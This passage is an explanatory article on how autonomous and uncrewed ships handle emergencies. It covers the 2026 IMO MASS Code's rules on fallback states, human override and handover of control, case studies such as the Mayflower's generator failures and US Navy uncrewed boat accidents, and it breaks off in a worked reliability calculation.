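# Autonomous captains in emergencies at sea: reliability, handover to humans and accountability

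## What a captain does in an emergency, and what a machine can take over

An autonomous ship can operate, to a varying degree, without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls it a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship, or MASS. An uncrewed surface vessel, or USV, is a usually small boat that sails with nobody aboard, steered by software, a remote operator, or both. A vessel can be both autonomous and uncrewed, or only one of these. For example, a boat that someone steers by joystick from an office is uncrewed but hardly autonomous, and an autonomous ferry may carry a crew and several hundred passengers.

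A ship's captain is known in law as the master, the person in legal command of the ship. In May 2026 the IMO adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, under which the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). An "autonomous captain" therefore means software that does part of a master's job, and emergencies show most clearly how large that part can be.

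### The master's tasks when things go wrong

Emergency work at sea breaks down into about seven tasks, and machines suit some of them much better than others.

Someone has to notice that something is wrong. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREG) require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight, by hearing and by all other available means. Radar and cameras do much of this well and do not tire. Satoru Kuwahara, a former seafarer who directs Japan's autonomous ship project, points out in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026) that people see poorly at night and that their sight and concentration decline with age. But a sensor detects only what it was built to detect. An engineer may smell hot insulation or feel an odd vibration through the deck, signs of a fault for which there may be no alarm.

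The master must then judge which of several problems matters most and what risk to accept in dealing with it. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, forbids owners and charterers from preventing a decision that the master thinks necessary for safety. Software can calculate the risk of collision with every ship nearby and plan a route around them. Weighing a grounding against a collision is harder to automate, because somebody must decide before the voyage how much weight to give each.

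Meanwhile, the master must keep the ship from harming anyone else. The master slows down, turns away from traffic or drops the anchor, and warns other vessels. One warning is two red lights, one above the other, which mean that the ship cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. Software can do all of this as long as the rudder, engine or anchor winch still has power.

Machines do worst at repair and containment. An automatic system can start a standby generator, close a valve or flood an engine room with extinguishing gas, but it cannot replace a burst pipe. *Analyzing the Feasibility of an Unmanned Cargo Ship for Different Operational Phases* lists international regulations and the frequent maintenance that power and propulsion systems need among the biggest obstacles to running a large cargo ship without people.

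Calling for help is the easiest task to hand over to a machine, and part of it has long been automated. Large ships carry a distress beacon that floats free and starts transmitting by itself if they sink. A person is still better at the conversation that follows, about what has happened and what help would be useful, but that person can be ashore.

A master must also help other people in distress at sea, as far as the ship's safety allows. Cameras can find a person in the water and software can steer the ship towards them, but getting them out requires people or equipment designed for the purpose.

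Last, only the master can give the order to abandon ship. With nobody aboard, that decision is much less serious. Someone or something must still decide whether to let the boat drift, send a tug or give it up, and judge whether it endangers others in the meantime. But an empty boat also has nobody aboard to make repairs.

### Four kinds of emergency, on one small boat

Reach Remote 1 is a 24-metre uncrewed boat that maps and inspects the seabed for the Norwegian company Reach Subsea. Qualified people called remote operators run it from a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which they operate some or all of its functions. In October 2025 the Norwegian Maritime Authority permitted the boat to sail without a support vessel alongside, according to Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025). Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, quotes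 Bjørg Mathisen Døving, a vice-president at Reach Remote, who recalls having to convince the authorities that control was as good as on a crewed vessel, or better. The four kinds of emergency test that demanding standard in different ways.

An emergency may be a failure of the ship itself, such as a loss of power, jammed steering or a fire. On a boat like this, the onboard software acts first and switches to whatever backup exists. The remote operator reads the alarms and tries a restart. If neither works, help has to travel, and it has farther to come because the support vessel went home. Carsten Haagensen, an executive at the survey company Ocean Infinity, argues in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026) that recovery has to be planned in advance because nobody can count on reaching the machinery at once. Haagensen sells such operations, which gives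 some weight to the admission that they are more demanding than the old way of working.

A ship can also lose its position or its connection to shore while its machinery is working normally. Ships find their position mainly with satellite systems such as GPS, known collectively as GNSS, and an uncrewed boat also needs a data connection to its remote operations centre. Losing that connection is called a lost link. Disruption isn't always deliberate. Seagulls nested on the satellite antennas of Reach Remote 1 and occasionally disrupted its connectivity, according to Døving in *Remote control*, published by the Norwegian technology group Kongsberg. During a complete lost link, the remote operator can do nothing, and the boat can only do what it was programmed to do beforehand. A crew on board could still keep a lookout and take a bearing on a lighthouse.

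A ship may also have to help other people in distress when nothing is wrong on board. Software may detect a raft or a swimmer, but a remote operator will normally have to confirm what the camera shows, tell the coastguard and decide how close to bring the boat. An uncrewed boat made the first rescue of its kind in June 2026, so such rescues are possible, but a survey boat with no ladder or deck space may be able to do little more than stand by and report.

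In the remaining kind of emergency, the officer keeping watch alone on the bridge falls asleep, collapses or walks away. The case for software is strongest here, because nothing is wrong with the ship except that nobody is paying attention. Software can sound an alarm in another cabin and keep the ship clear of traffic until somebody comes. Uncrewed boats can have the same problem, because the people watching them from a remote operations centre can also doze off or be busy with another vessel.

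Several technical terms describe how far such a boat has departed from normal operation. Each system or function has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. For a camera that detects small craft, these might be daylight and clear air. The boat as a whole has an operational envelope, the capabilities and limits within which it can operate safely. If fog makes the camera useless but the radar still gives a good picture, the boat is in a degraded state, because one function has left its design domain but the boat is still inside its envelope. If the radar then fails too and the boat cannot stay inside its envelope, it enters a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, such as stopping and holding position. In an override, a person takes over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. The takeover time runs from the alert until that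 person is in effective control, which requires knowing where the other ships are as well as having a hand on the joystick.

### Why "autonomous" rarely means "unsupervised"

Regulators largely agree with Haagensen that "uncrewed doesn't mean unattended." In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported the IMO's position that no autonomous ship now in use should sail without a person who either controls it or can step in. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2024) also describes a legal obstacle, which is that American law requires or presumes that every ship has a crew aboard and in control.

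Ships also need people for practical reasons. MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore*, an overview of the commercial market, finds that navigation may be autonomous, but mission planning, maintenance and the handling of exceptions still rely heavily on people. Emergencies are such exceptions. The Japanese design Kuwahara describes also relies on people: the bridge can be empty when conditions permit, but they step in when traffic is dense and the risk of collision is high, or when the system becomes less stable. This division of labour is sensible, but it means people take over at the most difficult moments, after a stretch with little to do.

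Shore supervision adds to the difficulty because its economics depend on sharing staff between ships. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF puts the saving in crew from using Reach Remote 1 at 75 per cent, but much of the work has moved ashore. For cargo ships, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, the gain comes when one crew ashore can oversee several vessels. SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime have developed screens for this that normally show only the most critical information from each ship. When one ship has a problem, an alert sounds and the screens switch to a full view of it. If several ships have trouble at once, another shore crew takes responsibility for some of them. A demonstration in the Oslofjord in late May 2026 showed that people can manage several vessels as one fleet in real conditions. Handling simultaneous failures still depends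 on staffing as much as on software, because a spare crew must be available, awake and able to respond quickly.

Staff at the shore centre in Japan monitor ships remotely and support those on board or the operating company, but do not intervene in the automatic navigation, according to ITmedia's *自動運航船を“動く技術”から“使える技術”へ*. Control passes to the crew on the ship. By contrast, staff at the Norwegian centre in Horten can take over the container ship Yara Birkeland and steer it remotely, Kongsberg's *The first electric autonomous ship ever* reports. "A human can take over" may therefore mean someone on board or someone ashore using a satellite link. If that link is lost, only the person on board can still take over.

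### The fleet in late 2026

Uncrewed operation has advanced furthest in small boats. MarineLink reports that in June 2026 the British authorities followed Norway in approving Reach Remote 1 for fully remote operation, which opens most of the North Sea to it. Its work is no longer experimental. The energy company Equinor hired it to inspect about 3,500 kilometres of gas pipeline, and Reach Subsea (2026) estimates that three Equinor contracts would fill most of the boat's second and third quarters. Its sister vessel works in Australian waters. PortNews' *Lloyd’s Register certifies ACUA, XOCEAN and Fugro uncrewed vessels* (2026) reports that in Britain the classification society Lloyd's Register, a private body that checks vessels against technical standards, has certified uncrewed boats for ACUA Ocean, XOCEAN and Fugro, as well as a minehunting vessel for the Royal Navy.

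Larger ships still carry people. The table gives the latest published position of the best-known ones, with Reach Remote 1 for comparison.

| Vessel | Type | People aboard | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach Remote 1 (Norway) | 24 m survey boat | None | Norwegian permit to sail without a support vessel since October 2025 |
| Marit (Norway) | Electric cargo vessel crossing the Oslofjord | Two | Awaiting final approval in mid-2026 |
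| Yara Birkeland (Norway) | Electric container ship | Three, with a cut to two planned (undated report) | In commercial service since 2022 |
| Olympia Dream Seto (Japan) | 66 m ferry for 500 passengers | Crew | Passed government inspection in December 2025 |
| Genbu (Japan) | 135 m container ship | Crew | Passed in January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 (Japan) | 174 m vehicle and cargo ship | Crew | Passed in March 2026 |
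| Mikage (Japan) | 65 m container ship | Crew | Passed in March 2026 |

Norway is moving its crews ashore one post at a time. Three ships now sail without a chief engineer aboard, and one engineer oversees them from a remote operations centre. When the trial began in 2024, Kongsberg named the ships as Yara Birkeland, Marit and Marit's sister ship Therese. The navigator is to move ashore next, then the captain. Starting with the chief engineer makes sense because the job already consists largely of monitoring automatic systems, but it also removes the person who knows most about repairs. Progress has been slower than the technology alone would suggest. Yara Birkeland made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023, but about a year later its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, still had three people aboard for regulatory reasons.

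Japan has put larger autonomous ships into service, but with crews still aboard. MEGURI2040, a programme funded by the charitable Nippon Foundation, has four ships on commercial routes at what it calls Level 4. The foundation borrows the term from the car industry for fully autonomous navigation in a designated area under certain conditions, according to its *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). Riviera's *ClassNK awards first MASS notation to coastal container ship* reports that Genbu's system can take the ship from berth to berth, but the crew monitors it and can take control if there are any issues. The foundation has described the programme's goal in different ways. In March it wanted autonomous navigation to account for half of domestic shipping by 2040; by August, in an update from The Nippon Foundation (2026), half of the coastal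 fleet was to be "crewless". The difference matters when planning for an engine-room fire, because a crewless ship would have nobody aboard to fight it.

The public evidence for the Japanese systems concerns ordinary navigation more than emergencies. The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026) describes a demonstration on 10 December 2025 in which the organisers placed other vessels in the path of Olympia Dream Seto. The ferry detected them, steered around them and docked by itself while the captain watched a monitor and touched nothing. This is good evidence that the system can avoid collisions when its equipment is working, but the demonstration did not test a blackout or a false position. A foundation official justified the technology on that occasion with the familiar figure that human error causes 80 per cent of maritime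 accidents. That figure leaves out the breakdowns that crews put right before they became accidents, and the ferry still has a crew to deal with such breakdowns.

Autonomous systems are nevertheless meant to make smaller crews possible. Kuwahara gives the example of a coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more, which normally sails with six navigation watchkeepers, two to a watch. Software would replace one of each pair, and the chief engineer would move ashore. If the one officer on the bridge collapsed at night, the software would be the only lookout until someone else woke up.

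## The 2026 international code: safe limits, fallback and override

Before 2026, governments deciding whether software could be a ship's only lookout had little international guidance beyond interim guidelines for trials. They now have the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, which IMO (2026) adopted in May as resolution MSC.595(111). Under the code, every autonomous ship needs written limits and a planned response for when it can no longer stay within them. The ship's designers propose the limits, and the flag state (the country that registers and certifies the ship and enforces the rules on it) decides whether to accept them.

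### Which ships the code covers

The code applies to cargo ships covered by the first chapter of SOLAS and to the remote operations centres that run them. In practice these are large cargo ships trading internationally, according to MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships*. The code excludes passenger ships, warships, naval auxiliaries, other government ships on non-commercial service and high-speed cargo craft. An eligible ship needs the code only where its flag state finds the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient for its autonomous or remote operations.

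None of the seven vessels in the table above fits that description well. Olympia Dream Seto carries passengers, Reach Remote 1 is too small, and the other five carry cargo on domestic routes. ClassNK (2026), a Japanese classification society, approved Genbu's autonomous navigation system in April, but issued its own notation rather than a certificate under the code. The resolution also invites governments to apply the code, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, which would include most of today's uncrewed boats.

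The code applies to each function separately, so a ship with a crew aboard can still be subject to it. If software navigates while engineers on board run the machinery, the navigation has to comply.

A flag state that uses the code issues one certificate for the ship and another for each remote operations centre that operates it. The record attached to the ship's certificate lists every fallback state, the conditions for entering it and the response that should follow. If there are several fallback states, the record also gives the order in which the ship should try them. An investigator can therefore compare what the ship did with what its owner had promised. *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, by the Norwegian classification society DNV, notes that risk assessment and the flag state remain central to approval. The benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional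 ship.

### One ship in thickening fog

Chapter 8 of the code sets out what should happen as a ship's condition gets worse. The table follows the chapter's order and adds the "unsafe state", which the code defines in chapter 4.

| Condition of the ship | Term in the code | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One function has left its design domain, but the ship is inside its envelope | Degraded state | The ship continues within its limits |
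| The ship cannot stay inside its envelope | Fallback state | The ship carries out a predefined response and tries to get back inside its envelope |
| The deviation goes beyond the predefined fallback state | No separate term | People activate a contingency plan |
| The ship is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state | Unsafe state | Chapter 8 gives none under this name |

Suppose a container ship is sailing along a coast at night at 14 knots with nobody aboard. Its master sits in a remote operations centre, and software navigates using two radars, several cameras and the position signals that other ships transmit. The cameras' design domain requires visibility of at least two nautical miles. The ship's envelope allows it to sail in thicker fog as long as one radar works, the speed stays below 8 knots and there are no more than five other ships within six miles. These figures are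 all invented because the code has none. Its template for describing a ship's operations includes a suggested limit of "X" ships within six nautical miles, with the X left for the designers to fill in.

As visibility falls towards two miles, the operators should get an alert that the cameras are about to leave their design domain. When visibility drops to one mile, the ship slows below 8 knots and carries on in a degraded state. One radar then fails, and the operators get another alert because the ship has lost its backup. The ship is still inside its envelope, because the designers foresaw sailing on one radar.

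The code classes all of this as normal operation, which it defines as operation within the envelope. An experienced officer would be unlikely to call a ship with useless cameras and a broken radar normal. If designers write a generous envelope, their ship will rarely enter a fallback state, even when much of its equipment has stopped working. The risk assessment and the flag state's review are supposed to catch an envelope that is too generous, but whether they do depends largely on how sceptical the reviewers are.

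Now the second radar fails. The software still receives signals from large ships, but it cannot detect a yacht or a small fishing boat that transmits nothing. The ship has left its envelope and must enter a fallback state. It might slow to the lowest speed at which it can still steer, sound its fog signal and hold position away from the main traffic. The code leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the designers, but they must fix in advance how the ship enters the fallback state, what it does there and how it recovers, and all of this must be testable. The ship must also notify the remote operators that it is entering the fallback state.

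A fallback state must not itself create an intolerable risk. Even stopping can be dangerous, because a ship that stops in a busy lane in fog becomes an obstacle to other ships. Under the code, some ships should therefore have more than one independent fallback state available at any time, depending on the risk assessment. Holding position and steering to an anchorage are not independent if both rely on the same satellite receiver, because a single fault would remove both options.

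Suppose next that the tide is stronger than the ship's thrusters and carries the ship towards a sandbank. The fallback state no longer keeps it safe, so the contingency plan begins. The operators might drop the anchor remotely, warn nearby ships and call a tug. Chapter 8 covers this stage in a single sentence. The chapter on safety management adds that people should adjust the plan to the situation and that the ship and the centre should mobilise their resources promptly. By then the software can do little, and the outcome depends on people and on how far away the tug is.

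An unsafe state could also arise without the software detecting it. If the second radar froze and kept supplying its last good picture, the software would find nothing wrong and would not begin a fallback. The ship would continue at nearly 8 knots with no means of seeing small craft, outside its envelope but not in a fallback state. The code lists an alert for a ship that cannot enter a fallback state when it should, but no alert will sound if the software has not detected the problem.

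The whole sequence therefore depends on one requirement in paragraph 8.3.2.2, that each system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its design domain. Fog is fairly easy to detect because an instrument can measure it. It is much harder to detect that a sensor is supplying wrong but plausible data, and the code does not specify how reliable the detection has to be.

The code's wording also leaves some terms open to dispute. Under chapter 9, a ship that keeps operating at a reduced level after a failure is in a fallback state, but under chapter 8 the same ship may count only as degraded. The classification determines which response the ship's record must contain, so designers would benefit from agreeing on it with the flag state before the ship sails.

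### Alerts, override and transfer of control

People ashore can help only if they hear about a problem in time and understand it. Under Chapter 13, each situation should trigger no more than one alert, where practicable. Otherwise, one failed radar could set off alerts from every system that uses its data. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. The master should receive alerts at all times. Operators who watch several ships should see alerts sorted by ship and be able to hand one ship's alerts to a colleague, much as the Norwegian screens described earlier allow. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm, which is a high-priority alert.

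Three chapters of the code contain rules on override. Under paragraph 8.7, the crew and remote operators in charge must be able to understand the system's output, check its decisions and intervene. Paragraph 10.7 requires software to be designed so that people can take control "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption". Under paragraph 16.5, which covers navigation, the means of override should be simple to use, work immediately and be independent of the system being overridden. The independence condition rules out, for example, a stop button that exists only on the navigation computer's screen, because it would freeze along with the computer.

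Control may also have to pass from one place to another, for example if the remote operations centre loses power while the ship is waiting in the fog. Paragraph 18.2.5 requires that a transfer remain possible then and that the ship stay under control throughout. Only one location may have control at a time, and both the ship and the centre must show clearly which one it is. These conditions guard against two operators giving the ship conflicting orders, or each assuming that the other is steering. The new control station must also receive all the necessary information, because someone who takes over without the current alerts and voyage plan knows almost nothing about the ship's situation.

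Taking the controls is different from taking command. Several masters may be responsible for a ship during one voyage, but only one at a time. A new master must have enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before accepting responsibility. If an emergency begins during a change of master, the outgoing master must remain in charge until the new one is ready. Legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that maritime rules have traditionally tied the master's authority to the bridge, and that the code keeps the office of master but removes this tie.

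### Immediate control and ample time

Under paragraph 16.5, a person must be able to take control immediately. Under paragraph 8.7.4, the same person should have "ample time" to understand the situation before assuming responsibility. These requirements are compatible because 16.5 covers how quickly the equipment must respond once someone uses it, while 8.7.4 covers the time people need before they can use it well.

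Both can be met if the ship stays safe while the operator works out what is happening, which is largely what the early alerts and the fallback state are for. Suppose another vessel appears one nautical mile dead ahead of the container ship, approaching at 12 knots. If the container ship is moving towards it at 8 knots, they will meet in three minutes. If the container ship has already stopped, the operator has five minutes. An alert ten minutes earlier, when the first radar failed, would have helped more than stopping, provided that the operator used the time to start studying the traffic.

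The arrangement fails when danger develops faster than the fallback state can contain it. A steering failure in a narrow channel may leave less than a minute to act, and an operator who gets control immediately may still not know which way to turn. Paragraph 8.7.2 addresses this by requiring crew and operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over without risk to the task. Read strictly, that would require someone to follow the ship's situation continuously, which would be hard to combine with the plan to save money by having one crew ashore watch several ships. The code partly accounts for this conflict. If a centre approved to control one ship wants to add a second, the flag state may have to re-examine the assumptions behind the approval.

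Neither the chapters nor the two annexes of IMO's text give a takeover time in seconds, though they do require data to be stored for at least 30 days. The omission is understandable because the code is meant to set goals and leave the technical solution open. The time available also varies. A ship in mid-ocean may have half an hour while a ship entering port has only moments, so a single worldwide limit would be far too strict for the first or far too loose for the second.

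But inspectors cannot measure "ample", so two flag states could approve similar ships with very different staffing and both say that they had followed the code. A better solution would be for each operator to state a takeover time for each part of the voyage and prove it in tests. A flag state could already ask for a measured time at two points in the approval process, although nothing requires it to. Owners must submit a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines, detailed enough for the flag state to judge the operators' workload, and remote operators must take part in realistic trials before certification.

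If the two requirements ever conflict, the code's structure favours the one on ample time, because it is in Part II, whose principles apply in all cases. The rule on immediate override is in Part III, where the flag state can agree to waive whole chapters that do not suit a ship's operations.

### When the master cannot be reached

Another difficulty comes from the voyage plan, the route and instructions that the ship follows from one port to the next. Under paragraph 16.4.1.1, the navigation system should not be able to use or change a plan until the master has checked and approved it. The wording implies a technical lock as well as an instruction to the crew. The rule keeps software from changing the route without the master's knowledge, which is sensible while the master is available. The code does not specify what happens when the master is ill, asleep and unreachable by phone, or cut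 off by a lost link.

Readers have to piece together from several paragraphs of the code what the system may do on its own. It may continue along the approved route within preset deviation limits, and it may change course and speed to avoid a collision or grounding. It may also enter a fallback state, since the flag state has already accepted those states. If conditions call for a departure from the plan, the system must alert the master and must carry on if the master doesn't answer. It may not choose another port or take a long detour around a storm unless the approved plan already includes that option.

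These permissions can conflict. Suppose the container ship may stray half a mile from its route, but giving way to a ferry would take it a mile off. The code has no express rule for this case. The best reading is that the ship should give way first and then either return to its route or enter a fallback state. COLREG is binding, whereas the code is voluntary, and letting the ship hit a ferry to respect a safety limit would defeat the limit's purpose. Designers should still build in that priority explicitly, because software will follow whichever limit its programmers made absolute.

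Having a remote operator at the desk helps. Chapter 13 provides for designated operators to take control until an emergency is over, and under chapter 18, remote operators should be able to take all decisions needed for safe remote operation. An operator could therefore steer the ship out of danger by hand, but probably could not approve a new voyage plan, because the text reserves approval for the master. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the committee that adopted the code agreed that there was no need "at this stage" for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks.

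An owner can fill much of the gap. The company can keep on call a second qualified master who already knows the ship, since a substitute needs time to become familiar with it before taking command. The master can also approve alternatives before departure, such as a list of anchorages and the conditions for using each one, because the code does not forbid including them in the voyage plan.

If nobody can contact the ship, it has only the options that people wrote down beforehand. This caution is probably right while there is so little experience of software making such decisions at sea. However, the weather may get worse for a day while the ship is in a fallback state, which is supposed to keep it safe until it can return to its envelope. A master aboard might run for shelter early, but an uncrewed ship without that option in its plan would hold its position into the storm. Its contingency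 plan might also depend on the people it cannot contact.

### A trial period without a framework

The code took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary for now so that countries can try it before it becomes binding. Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code* compares this trial, officially called the experience-building phase, to a stress test, because nobody yet knows how well the rules work in practice.

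The working group that finished the code in May ran out of time to discuss how to run the trial. It left this to the committee's next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of early December, the trial was therefore under way without an agreed framework, a reporting form or a common data store. The December working group is due to draft a framework and a form, set requirements for the data store, and decide what to ask of IMO's specialist sub-committees.

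Governments and industry have already made suggestions for the trial period. Japan proposed a standard feedback form with three categories of response, and South Korea proposed three stages, modelled on the IMO's experience with its ballast water convention. The questions will matter more than the number of stages. Collecting only accident reports would reveal little about takeover, because there are few such ships and accidents are rare. It would be much more useful to record each time a ship enters a fallback state, how long an operator takes to respond and whether the software noticed the fault by itself. Saudi Arabia had asked for the code to cover the interaction between people and automation, but the committee put that off to the trial period as well.

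Work on the binding version should begin in 2028, according to IMO's announcement of the code. IMO plans to adopt it by 1 July 2030, with a new chapter of SOLAS to make it compulsory, and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations in May called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Others argued that the 2030 target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules, and many developing countries still lack the technical staff to oversee such ships. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the date, accepting that the committee might have to revisit it.

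## Breakdowns and loss of control on boats with no crew

Governments will have to write the binding rules with little evidence from large ships with no crew, because hardly any exist. Most publicly recorded breakdowns were on research boats and naval craft that the code does not cover. In some cases the machinery failed while the software kept working, and in others people or software lost control of a boat whose engines were running well enough.

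### The Mayflower's generator

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship was a 50-foot trimaran. ProMare, a non-profit marine research organisation, led the project, and IBM provided much of the software, including a navigation program called the AI Captain. The boat ran on a battery charged by solar panels, with a generator that started automatically when the battery needed topping up. In June 2021 it left Plymouth in England for Plymouth in Massachusetts, a voyage that should have taken about three weeks, according to Fortune (2021).

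IBM's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship* (2021) gives ProMare's account of the Mayflower's breakdown. The boat had covered some 450 nautical miles when it lost power and speed on the evening of 17 June. The team ashore concluded from the data that the generator probably had a mechanical fault that they could not repair remotely, and ordered the boat home. It sailed for 30 hours before its speed fell to about 3 knots. It then went into a loiter mode, which saved the remaining electricity for communications and video. On 19 June ProMare sent a support boat to the position the Mayflower was transmitting, and the team got a line onto the Mayflower.

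In dry dock the team found that a flexible metal coupling between the generator and its exhaust had fractured. Without the generator, the Mayflower had only its solar panels, which produced too little power in bad weather for the boat to continue.

The software coped well with the breakdown, but it could not repair the broken coupling. It could still avoid hazards and report its position, and engineers sent it corrections during the recovery as the boat's needs changed. Loitering was a sensible fallback, since a boat that had used its last power on propulsion would have been much harder to find. A critic quoted in Professional Mariner pointed out that the designers had chosen solar power partly to reduce the number of things that could break. The criticism is fair, although the coupling was part of the generator they had kept for cloudy days.

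ProMare ordered a new generator, redesigned the coupling and tried again. The boat sailed on 27 April 2022 (IBM, *Mayflower Autonomous Ship 2022 Transatlantic Crossing Attempt Now Underway*, 2022). On 6 May ProMare reported another mechanical failure and diverted the boat to Horta in the Azores, where engineers traced the problem to an isolation switch connected with the generator (The Maritime Executive). The boat did not need the switch to navigate by itself (The Maritime Executive, *Updated: Mayflower Autonomous Ship to Resume Trip After Brief Problem*, 2022), but a team member still had to fly to the islands (Press Herald, 2022). After two storms had passed, the command centre in Plymouth restarted the boat remotely (New Atlas, *Mayflower autonomous ship successfully crosses the Atlantic*).

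The next fault, at the end of May, was in the circuit that charged the generator's starter batteries. On 30 May the team also had to switch to the backup navigation computer. Seapower (2022) reports that ProMare then chose Halifax, Canada, as the closest viable port. The Mayflower arrived there under tow on 5 June, 40 days after setting out. In The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Completes Atlantic Crossing in Canada*, project director Brett Phaneuf described "intermittent, low-level failures" and said the team had decided against taking more risks. Later in June the boat sailed on to Massachusetts in four days (WBUR, 2022).

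Rob High, an IBM executive, told reporters that the autonomous system had worked "perfectly, flawlessly". That is hard to reconcile with the change of navigation computer, unless "the system" means only the software. But High was right about where most of the trouble lay, since three of the four faults the team made public over the two years were in or around the generator. Replacing the generator and its coupling fixed the part that failed in 2021, but other parts of the generator system then failed.

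People also made every decision that a master would have found difficult: to turn back, to shelter in the Azores, to give up the planned destination and to accept a tow. Luckily, the first breakdown happened within reach of a support boat and the second within reach of an island with an airport. In the middle of an ocean, the boat might have had to wait a week or more for help.

### Two accidents off California

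In June 2025 the US Navy was testing small, fast uncrewed boats off California. On the afternoon of 23 June, a support boat was towing one of them out of Channel Islands Harbor when the towed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers reached the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

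A few weeks later, during another test, one uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second uncrewed boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it on 20 August. The stalled boat appears to have been a 24-foot Corsair, built by Saronic, and the other a 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), built by BlackSea Technologies, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on its course afterwards.

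The only public explanation that covers both accidents comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge of them, who told Reuters that software failures and human error had combined, and that communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. Such a fault is plausible when one company builds the boat and another supplies the software that commands it. Each product may work as intended, but a message that means "ready" to one could mean "go" to the other. This example is hypothetical, and the Navy has published no technical findings that would confirm such a fault.

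There is fairly good evidence that the stalled boat in the July collision had a software fault, because officials were working on one when the other boat hit it. Much less is public about the moving boat. A GARC can run autonomously or under remote control, and the reports do not establish which it was doing. Either the software failed to avoid an obstacle, or a person was steering and did not see the stalled boat or could not turn in time. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the autonomous software. Two people told Reuters about the pause, but neither they nor the Pentagon said that L3Harris's software had caused the accident, and the company stood by its product.

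Human error is a more likely explanation for the June accident, but it is unproven. The Maritime Executive states that a human participant sent the stray command. The Navy did not confirm this, and its spokesperson did not answer DefenseScoop's question about whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. The source of the command may matter less for safety than it seems. A boat under tow does not need an engine that can be started remotely, and a switch that physically disconnects the starter would have blocked the command whatever its source. The Navy halted the activity for a safety review and promised additional procedures, but did not describe them.

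None of these reports describes anyone sending a stop command, so there is no basis for saying that one failed. There may have been no time to use one. A GARC can reach 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026), and at that speed it covers 200 metres in about 18 seconds. In that time, somebody would have had to notice the danger, identify the right boat and send the command, and the boat would have had to receive it and slow down. In the June accident, the distance was only the length of a towline.

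A stop command would not have helped the boat that had already stopped, which was now an obstacle to any boat that failed to notice it. A collision on Lake Erie in August 2024 showed that a boat with no crew can be the same kind of obstacle without breaking down. A 16-foot research boat belonging to NOAA, the US agency for ocean and weather science, was holding its position about five nautical miles offshore. Its pilot was working from home and its navigation cameras were off. A 45-foot motorboat ran over it at about 20 knots and destroyed it. The collision threw the motorboat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries.

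In October 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, published its findings on the Lake Erie collision between a motorboat and NOAA's uncrewed research boat (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The research boat stood only a foot out of the water in three-foot waves, and its fibreglass hull would have returned little radar signal. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* adds that the motorboat was operating lawfully without radar or a receiver for other vessels' position signals. The board found that NOAA had not adequately monitored its boat while the boat held position and had not kept a proper lookout. It asked the Coast Guard to set national standards for how visible uncrewed boats must be and how well they must avoid collisions.

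The Navy kept using both types of boat involved in the July accident. GARCs took part in a NATO exercise in June 2026 and a live-fire exercise off Hawaii the next month. A Corsair made the June 2026 rescue, according to The Business Standard's *What is the sea drone that rescued US helicopter crew?*. These missions suggest that the Navy considers the boats useful and the risk acceptable. They do not show how often the boats fail, and the Navy has not published a failure rate or said what it changed after the accidents.

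### How much a spare engine helps

A second generator can take over if the first breaks down. How much this helps depends on the length of the voyage and on whether both generators can fail for the same reason.

Suppose a boat needs one working generator throughout a voyage of 720 hours, or 30 days. Generators of this type run for an average of 2,000 hours between failures, a figure chosen for illustration. The voyage is little more than a third as long as that average, so a breakdown may seem unlikely. But if the generator has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing in each hour, it has to get through 720 of those hours in a row. The probability that it does so is

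(1 − 1/2000)^720 ≈ exp(−720/2000) = exp(−0.36) ≈ 0.70.

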